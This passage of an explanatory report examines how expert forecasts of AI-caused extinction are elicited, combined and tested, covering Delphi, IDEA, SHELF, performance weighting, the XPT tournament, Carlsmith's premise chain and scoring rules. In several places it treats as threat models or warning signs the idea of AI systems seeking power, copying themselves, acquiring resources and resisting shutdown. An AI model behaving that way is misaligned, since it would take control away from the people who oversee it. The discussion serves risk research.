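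| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean did best in both columns, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean. Extremising with an exponent of about 1.5 lowered the score further on a slightly larger set of questions, although that exponent worked best in hindsight. Pushing forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved as "yes", worked better than pushing them away from 50%, which fits the argument that extremising needs a sensible starting point.

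Weighting experts by skill can also help. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several methods in 49 studies where experts estimated quantities from their own fields. Compared with a plain average of the experts' best guesses, weighting those guesses by performance reduced the error by 43%. Combining the experts' full distributions reduced it by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights.

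None of this shows which rule is best for extinction. Most forecasting questions have answers in the middle of the scale, where the rules give nearly the same result. For answers of 20%, 30% and 40%, the mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 29.3%. For the five extinction answers, the mean is nearly four times the geometric mean. Even if a rule performed best on hundreds of ordinary questions, that wouldn't show how well it combines answers as far apart as one in a thousand and one in two.

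Extreme answers on Metaculus and in extinction surveys may also have different causes. A Metaculus user who gives an event 0.1% a week before the deadline often knows that it can hardly happen in time. Someone who gives 0.1% to extinction by 2100 has no comparable information, and might have written one in a million on a form with a different answer format. The logarithmic pool does well when extreme answers reflect knowledge, so its success on Metaculus is weak evidence that it will do well on questions where extreme answers may reflect confidence or the answer format.

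Scores are also little help in judging forecasts of very unlikely events. If humanity survives to 2100, whichever rule gave the lowest figure will score best. Telling whether 3.5% or 0.7% was closer to the truth would take roughly 100 comparable events. Three or four of them should happen if 3.5% is right, and probably one or none if 0.7% is.

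## How can experts be questioned so that their answers can be combined?

No combination rule can correct answers from people who understood the question differently or lacked facts that others in the group could have told them. Structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities, tries to solve these problems before anyone calculates an average. It uses defined questions, feedback and a combination rule chosen in advance. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the main versions back to Delphi, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, began developing in the 1950s. Four well-known procedures differ mainly in how much contact they allow between experts and how they produce a final figure.

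### Delphi

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes a way to combine experts' answers without a meeting. A coordinator sends everyone the same questionnaire, collects the answers anonymously and sends back a summary. Everyone then answers again. After the last round, the coordinator reports a statistic such as the median as the group's answer. This procedure avoids three problems with ordinary meetings. The people who talk most tend to have the most influence, whether or not they know the most, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and people give in to the majority.

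Dalkey tested Delphi on 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions of the kind answered in an almanac. Anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of later experiments, found that Delphi beat a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two, but showed no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. The review also warns that the typical laboratory version differs from the original idea of Delphi, for example in the participants' expertise and the feedback they get.

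It is unclear how much of this applies to extinction. In Dalkey's experiments, how much people changed their answers between rounds depended on how far those answers were from the group's median and from the truth. With an almanac question, the researcher can check whether a group has moved towards the right answer or only towards its own median. Nobody can check this for extinction, so agreement after several rounds might just be conformity. Dalkey also found that groups whose first answers were more spread out tended to make larger errors, which is a bad sign for extinction estimates, where some people answer 0.1% and others 50%.

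In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used Delphi to compare 24 risks. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's answers and the reasons others gave. On average, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

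"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so this percentage is not an estimate of extinction risk. Even after three rounds, the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks such as misaligned AI, which have no historical record, than about risks such as cybercrime, which have one. Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi reveals such disagreements but does not resolve them.

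### IDEA

People who communicate only through questionnaires can't easily ask one another what a word means. One participant might count a world governed by benevolent AI advisers as disempowerment while another does not, and they could go through three rounds of questionnaires without noticing. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets participants talk to one another but keeps their estimates private.

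In IDEA, participants first investigate the question on their own and make an estimate. They then see the group's estimates and discuss the differences. Afterwards, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied IDEA to the chance that a cybercrime group succeeds in developing and deploying malware. It explains that the discussion is for clearing up ambiguous language, thinking critically and sharing evidence, not for reaching a consensus.

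IDEA is also meant to reduce overconfidence by asking experts for more than one number. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the limits. An expert might estimate that an attack would cause between $2 million and $20 million of damage, with a best guess of $5 million and 70% confidence in the range. When the quantity is itself a probability, researchers can leave out the question about confidence. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, for example, describes asking only for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the chance that a scientific finding will replicate.

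In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) tested IDEA on geopolitical events whose outcomes later became known. IDEA did well compared with both an equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. The researchers credit the discussion with removing arbitrary differences in how people understood the questions. This is encouraging for AI risk, where definitions cause so much trouble, although geopolitical forecasters can draw on many more past cases.

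The procedure can take a lot of experts' time. One ransomware model in the cybersecurity study had ten risk factors, and experts had to assess each one for five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore had to give 50 sets of estimates and reasons, and with at least two rounds, the work took weeks or months.

### SHELF

A government department that uses expert opinion in a model usually needs one probability distribution and an explanation of it. An average of several experts' distributions may not match any expert's reasoning. Statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a trained facilitator helps the experts agree on a single distribution.

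The experts first read the same summary of the evidence. Each then privately writes down a plausible range for the quantity, a median, and the values that divide their probability into quarters. The facilitator turns these judgements into probability curves, shows them to the group and asks those furthest apart to explain their reasoning. Finally, the group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion, though nobody has to adopt it as their own opinion.

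SHELF has had much less testing against known answers than Delphi. In Dalkey's experiments, face-to-face discussion usually made estimates worse, which gives some reason for concern. But those discussion groups did not use SHELF's procedure for limiting the influence of dominant speakers, so the experiments are only indirect evidence against SHELF.

The impartial observer helps when experts differ moderately about a quantity, such as the year when AI will be able to do some job, but it would be harder to use for extinction. Suppose half a group gives extinction a probability of 0.1% and the other half gives it 25%. An observer who trusted both halves equally would choose about 12.5%, but the sceptics could reasonably object that no rational observer would choose a probability 125 times their own estimate.

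### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give all experts the same influence, even if some are much better at judging uncertainty than others. Roger Cooke's classical model, a form of performance weighting, measures this skill with test questions from the experts' own field. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

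These values divide the possibilities into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should therefore expect about one, nine, nine and one of the true answers to fall in the four intervals. The model compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p:

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large by chance. The model calculates it by comparing 2ND, where N is the number of questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose answers fall two, eight, eight and two across the four intervals scores 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have five in each and would score about 0.00014.

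The model also scores how informative an expert's ranges are. An expert who says a figure lies between one and a billion will seldom be wrong but is not much help. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold get no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less, so experts are unlikely to gain weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the truth.

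In the 49 studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared, performance weights produced smaller errors than equal weights. To test the weights fairly, researchers have to calculate them from some questions and check the results on others, because experts who were lucky on the first set will look skilled on it. Organisers can also combine the classical model with other procedures. For example, Hanea and colleagues tried weighting IDEA participants by their past performance. Good test questions are hard to find for AI extinction. Organisers could ask about next year's benchmark scores or investment in AI, but someone who predicts these well may be no better than others at judging the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

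### Four months of debate

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, used several of these ideas. Participants first made forecasts on their own and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, read and commented on one another's arguments, and could revise their forecasts before submitting final ones.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they instead tested bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They hoped that people who predicted others' forecasts well had understood views other than their own. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that these people gave much lower estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others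 gave 0.4%, while the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

*The Returns to Science* takes this as a sign that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments saw less risk. But people who assume that others think roughly as they do will predict others' answers better if their own view is common. Since most participants gave low probabilities, this assumption alone would make those with high estimates look worse at predicting others.

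Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views in four months. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In line with this explanation, those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

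Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics, but often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. The team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said that good conversations had often changed both people's minds, but perhaps never in a comment thread, and wanted calls instead. A third thought the many dropouts were partly to blame, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

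### Sceptics and worriers in one project

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, addressed some of these complaints. Published in 2024, it describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

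Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to greater attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

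The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement, the first being that participants had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. It found moderate evidence against this, since both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

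The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, participants looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

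That average is small partly because the sceptics gave the event only about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it did not, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% to be consistent, so they expected to learn little from the result. However, they could still learn a lot from the event if they were wrong about how likely it was.

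The third explanation, that the groups had different long-run expectations, had more support. Both groups expected AI to surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

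Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in wellbeing. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. On the original question, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. The later deadline and broader outcome reduced that ratio to 1.3, although it is unclear how much each contributed. Someone who saw the answers to only one question would badly misjudge how much the two groups disagreed.

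The institute also found evidence for the fourth explanation, a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived. Neither starting point is easy to refute in eight weeks. The concerned participants also had more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real AI systems behave dangerously.

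Continued disagreement is fairly common in this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had completed joint studies with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

If each participant in the institute's project had given their group's final median, the mean for all 22 would be about 10%. If the 22 had instead been 16 sceptics and six concerned participants, it would be 5.5%. When debate leaves two groups this far apart, the combined figure mostly reflects how many people the organisers invited from each, so it is better to report their results separately.

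### Breaking the question into steps

Another way to make a hard question more manageable is to split it into easier ones. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the risk from power-seeking AI, assigning each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
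| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek unintended power is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

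The result is sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance if the first has happened. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who ignores this connection and multiplies 50% by 50% will get 25%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, finds that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling such connections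 takes a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

Adding steps can lower the result even if nothing new makes the outcome less likely. Many people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Suppose every step in an argument deserves 99%, but a cautious person never goes above 90%:

| Number of steps | Product at 99% each | Product at 90% each |
|---|---|---|
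| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 6 | 94% | 53% |
| 12 | 89% | 28% |

An analyst could therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into enough steps. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is a weak check, as he concedes, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better check would randomly assign people to a direct question, a chain of three steps or a chain of six, and compare the results.

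The product also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. AI systems might seek power even if they lack some of the abilities in the first premise, or someone might build them out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and his estimate is not meant to cover catastrophes in which people misuse AI that they control. If the missing routes had a combined probability of 3% and could not occur together with the original route, the total would be about 8%. A chain therefore gives a lower bound on the total risk, if its probabilities are not too high. The workshop report makes the same point about models that cover only some scenarios, and describes them as less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

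Adding steps that must all occur tends to push an estimate down, while listing more routes, any of which would be enough, tends to push it up, as support theory predicts. An analyst who uses decomposition has to watch for both biases. More detail can also give a false sense of accuracy when there is little evidence for each number, as participants in the workshop warned.

Carlsmith replies that a single direct estimate can have the same faults but hides them. Someone who answers 5% without listing any steps may have forgotten that several things must go wrong, and nobody else can tell. He offers his numbers less as a precise forecast than as a way to help people disagree productively.

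Suppose one person accepts all of Carlsmith's probabilities and another changes only the third, from 40% to 4%. Their overall estimates are 5.1% and 0.5%. The tenfold gap comes entirely from how hard they think it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, so they don't need to argue about when advanced AI will arrive. Two people with the same overall estimate may also find that they disagree about every step. Breaking the question into steps can therefore show where people disagree, even when the overall estimate is unreliable.

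### A protocol for an AI extinction question

A survey of AI extinction risk could combine the best parts of these procedures. It would have at least two panels, such as a random sample of AI researchers and a group of experienced forecasters, and would report each panel's results separately.

The main question could define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, as the XPT did. It should say that AI must be the cause, and whether that includes people deliberately using AI to kill. A second question would cover extinction or disempowerment. It would define disempowerment and give a few borderline cases, such as people freely following the advice of AI systems that serve their interests. The organisers should test the wording first. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using a draft of their severity scale, and changed some of its thresholds as a result.

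Every expert would estimate the probability of extinction by each of several dates. They would also estimate the probability of AGI by 2050, and the probability of extinction by 2100 both if AGI arrives by 2050 and if it doesn't. The questionnaire would define AGI and state that the main questions are unconditional. For every probability, respondents would give a low value, a high value and a best estimate, as in the IDEA protocol.

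The organisers would randomly give half of each panel a percentage box that accepts decimals and the other half a "1 in X" box. Neither form would include examples of rare events, so the answer format would be the only difference between the two forms. Respondents would keep the same format throughout.

Software would then check the answers for consistency. Suppose someone enters these best estimates:

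| Caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 0.5% | 3% | 2% | 9% |

The 2% is inconsistent with the 3% for the same outcome by 2036 and with the 3% for extinction alone by 2050. Suppose the same person gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2050, a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 if it does, and a 1% chance if it does not. Those answers imply an 8.2% chance of extinction by 2100 (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%), not 4%. The software would point out these conflicts and let the respondent decide what to change. The organisers would also keep the original answers, since they show how many people misunderstood the questions.

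Respondents would write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts also give a written rationale with each first estimate. Respondents would then discuss the largest differences by video call in groups of three to five, a size that one XPT participant suggested. Each group would have a moderator and include people with high and low estimates. Afterwards everyone would answer again in private, with no pressure to agree. Publishing the results of both rounds would show whether the discussion had changed the answers.

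The organisers would choose and publish the combination rule before collecting any answers. The repliCATS project, which uses IDEA to predict whether scientific findings will replicate, registered several combination methods in advance, according to *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*. For extinction, the median of each panel's second-round estimates would be a reasonable main result, along with the range of the middle half of the estimates. A single answer of 0% cannot determine the median. If every respondent's answers are consistent, the medians will also stay level or rise as deadlines get later and outcomes get broader.

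The rule should also cover cases where the two answer formats disagree. If one half of a panel gives a median of 2% and the other gives one in 30 million, the average is about 1%, which is about half of the larger figure. The organisers should commit to publishing both medians in that case. They could release anonymous individual answers so that others could calculate the mean or the geometric mean of odds, but they could not change the main result after seeing which method gave the more striking headline.

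## Can forecasts of extinction be tested in advance?

A well-run survey can show whether its respondents are consistent, but not whether they are right. Forecasters usually check that by comparing forecasts with outcomes, which requires an outcome and someone to record it. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to do so.

### Scores and payments

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The rule is proper if people expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and lower scores are better. For a single forecast of probability q, it is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not.

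In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The XPT's superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and its domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A forecast of 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and one of 8.6% scores 0.84. Both are worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

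The rule rewards honesty because of the square. If someone believes an event has a 5% chance and writes down q, the score they should expect is

0.05 × (1 − q)² + 0.95 × q²

Suppose forecasters who believe the risk of extinction is 5% are penalized by the square of the difference between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if extinction happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their expected penalty is 0.0475 if they write 5%, 0.05 if they write 0% and 0.07 if they write 20%, and no answer has a lower expected penalty than 5%. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of its square, their expected penalty would be 0.095 for writing 5% but only 0.05 for writing 0%, so they would do better to write 0% than to report what they believe.

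For a forecast of extinction, the first term drops out because nobody would be there to pay or be paid. The remaining term, 0.95 × q², is smallest when q is zero, so a forecaster who only wants the prize should answer 0%, whatever they believe.

Survival hardly separates honest forecasters either. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' median, and another gives it 5%. If humanity survives, they score 0.000016 and 0.0025. The likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, is

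0.996 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Survival would therefore be very weak evidence for the first person's view, whereas extinction would favour the second's by 12.5 to 1.

A bet on extinction can avoid the problem of the missing payout if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic lends the worried person money today and is repaid with interest in 2100 if humanity survives. But their disagreement changes the fair repayment by only 5%, or about 0.06 percentage points of interest a year over 74 years, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about inflation. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue more broadly in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments on existential risk get feedback slowly, and that good short-run substitutes for that feedback are hard to find.

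### The tournament's first 38 results

Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the XPT's organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including some on AI, bioweapons and renewable energy. On these, superforecasters and experts judging questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

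Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

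| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each row favours the experts by between two and four to one, which is much stronger evidence than a century of survival would provide. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is right only if the results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so a single misjudgment could have produced all four results.

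In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected facilities to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate only in climate technology. The overall tie may therefore be due as much to the mix of questions as to the forecasters' ability. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly explains the success of the simple formulas by noting that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

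Participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but these results gave them no basis for doing so. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because participants' accuracy differed little and someone's forecast of the price of hydrogen may be no guide to their judgment of AI. Still, neither side can use the tournament's record so far to dismiss the other.

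### Mathematics ahead of schedule

ESPAI provides another check, because its respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks. The two longest predicted waits were for mathematics. In October 2023, the combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get AI to do it.

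The second of these took less than three years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the six open Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that it was verified in Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematics. OpenAI had tried its model on all six problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," one of its researchers said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

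The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the proof and found every step valid. That August, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related question about primes, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that the problem itself was no closer to a solution.

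These two misses alone don't show that the researchers forecast badly. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would mean about a 7% chance within the first three. Events with a 7% chance do happen, and these two milestones attract attention because the forecasts missed by so much. A fair test would score all 39 tasks, including any that are taking longer than forecast. But the XPT's participants made the same kind of mistake about mathematics, and so did a much more recent panel.

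That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts about once a month from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In August and September 2025, a year before the Navier-Stokes proof, its organisers asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter 10% or less.

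The forecasters' written reasons are more useful than their scores. Many who gave high numbers cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes. A different company solved that problem. Many who gave low numbers were wrong about AI, because they thought these problems needed creative leaps beyond its current abilities. But many also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made the early dates nearly impossible. They were forecasting when the prize would be awarded, so they could have given low answers and still expected a proof in 2026.

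### Does a mistake about speed imply a mistake about danger?

An unconditional estimate with a deadline depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. The ninth LEAP survey, from May and June 2026, shows roughly how much this matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period before 2100. The estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if progress was so rapid that AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

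Suppose one person held those medians as beliefs and gave rapid progress a 20% chance. Ignoring the cases in between, that person should put the risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If the news from mathematics raises the 20% to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. That near-doubling is small next to the eightfold gap between the XPT's two groups on extinction, or the more than hundredfold gap that remained between sceptics and worriers after the Institute's later debate. Both sides in that debate expected AI to surpass people in most mental work by 2100 but still disagreed about what would follow.

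The speed of AI progress matters less to ESPAI's 5% estimate, because its question has no deadline. If a researcher expected human-level AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2030, the earlier date doesn't by itself make extinction more likely. The main reason to raise the estimate would be that society has less time to prepare. LEAP's forecasters gave the same reason for treating fast progress as riskier.

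People worried about extinction sometimes conclude from the missed forecasts that superforecasters expect too little change in general, and so underestimate extinction as well. The XPT's results give this some support, but they also support the opposite criticism of the experts, who overestimated change in climate technology and might be overestimating disasters too. Mathematics results also don't test the beliefs that matter most for extinction, such as whether capable AI systems will seek power and whether people can stop them. Someone who expects AI to be powerful could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about whether it will be hostile.

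### Predicting other people's forecasts

The XPT's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts rewarded intersubjective accuracy, which is how closely someone's predictions match the others' answers. If you predict that the experts' median will be 4% and it is 3%, you are off by one percentage point, and the organisers can pay you the next day. The hope is that careful people who share evidence will end up near the truth, so that the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth yourself.

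In the XPT, participants who predicted other people's forecasts well gave lower estimates of the risk, but that does not show that the lower estimates are right. The Olympiad question shows that a forecast can match the group's and still be badly wrong. Someone who predicted that the superforecasters would give AI's gold medal a 2.3% chance would have had perfect intersubjective accuracy. If they had also given 2.3% as their own forecast, their Brier score would have been 0.95. When a whole group shares a blind spot, the method rewards people for sharing it or for knowing about it. It can also penalise honesty, because a person who believes the risk is 20% but knows that colleagues will say 1% earns more by writing 1%, unless the organisers ask for both numbers and pay only for the prediction of colleagues' answers.

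Answers of this kind are also easy to misread. LEAP's first survey asked what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first published as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert might answer 23% because they are certain that about a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid, or because they see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will. The Institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

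### Events that would change the estimate

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that bear on extinction, and to agree beforehand how much each would change the estimate. Let U be extinction caused by AI by 2100, and let C be some warning sign by 2030, such as an AI system resisting shutdown on a large scale. Bayes' rule gives the probability of extinction once the warning has come:

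P(U|C) = P(C|U)P(U) / [P(C|U)P(U) + P(C|not U)P(not U)]

Someone puts the probability of extinction at 5%. They think the warning has a 40% chance of appearing by 2030 if humanity is heading for extinction and a 10% chance if it is not. The overall chance of the warning is therefore 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.115. If it appears, their estimate rises to 0.02 / 0.115, or 17.4%. If 2030 passes without it, their estimate falls to 3.4%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 5%, as it must be if the person's probabilities are consistent.

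A person who starts at 0.4% and interprets the warning the same way would go to 1.6%. Both people's odds have quadrupled, so the ratio between their odds is unchanged. The warning is also weak evidence about which of them is the better forecaster, because they gave it similar probabilities, 11.5% and 10.1%. An event can therefore be strong evidence about extinction while doing little to settle a disagreement. To settle one, the two sides need an event that they consider unequally likely or would interpret differently.

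In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for identifying earlier events that would change a forecast of extinction. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches according to whether particular events happen, and each path ends with the long-run estimate that would follow. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events would change their estimate of AI extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters then judged how likely the events were and how much each would change their own estimates.

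The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer to a question should change a person's belief on average. An event that would transform someone's view but almost certainly won't happen has little value, and so does a likely event that would hardly matter. One way to measure a person's uncertainty about extinction is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is their probability. The value of a question is the share of this uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. For the invented warning above, and the person who starts at 5%, it is about 7%.

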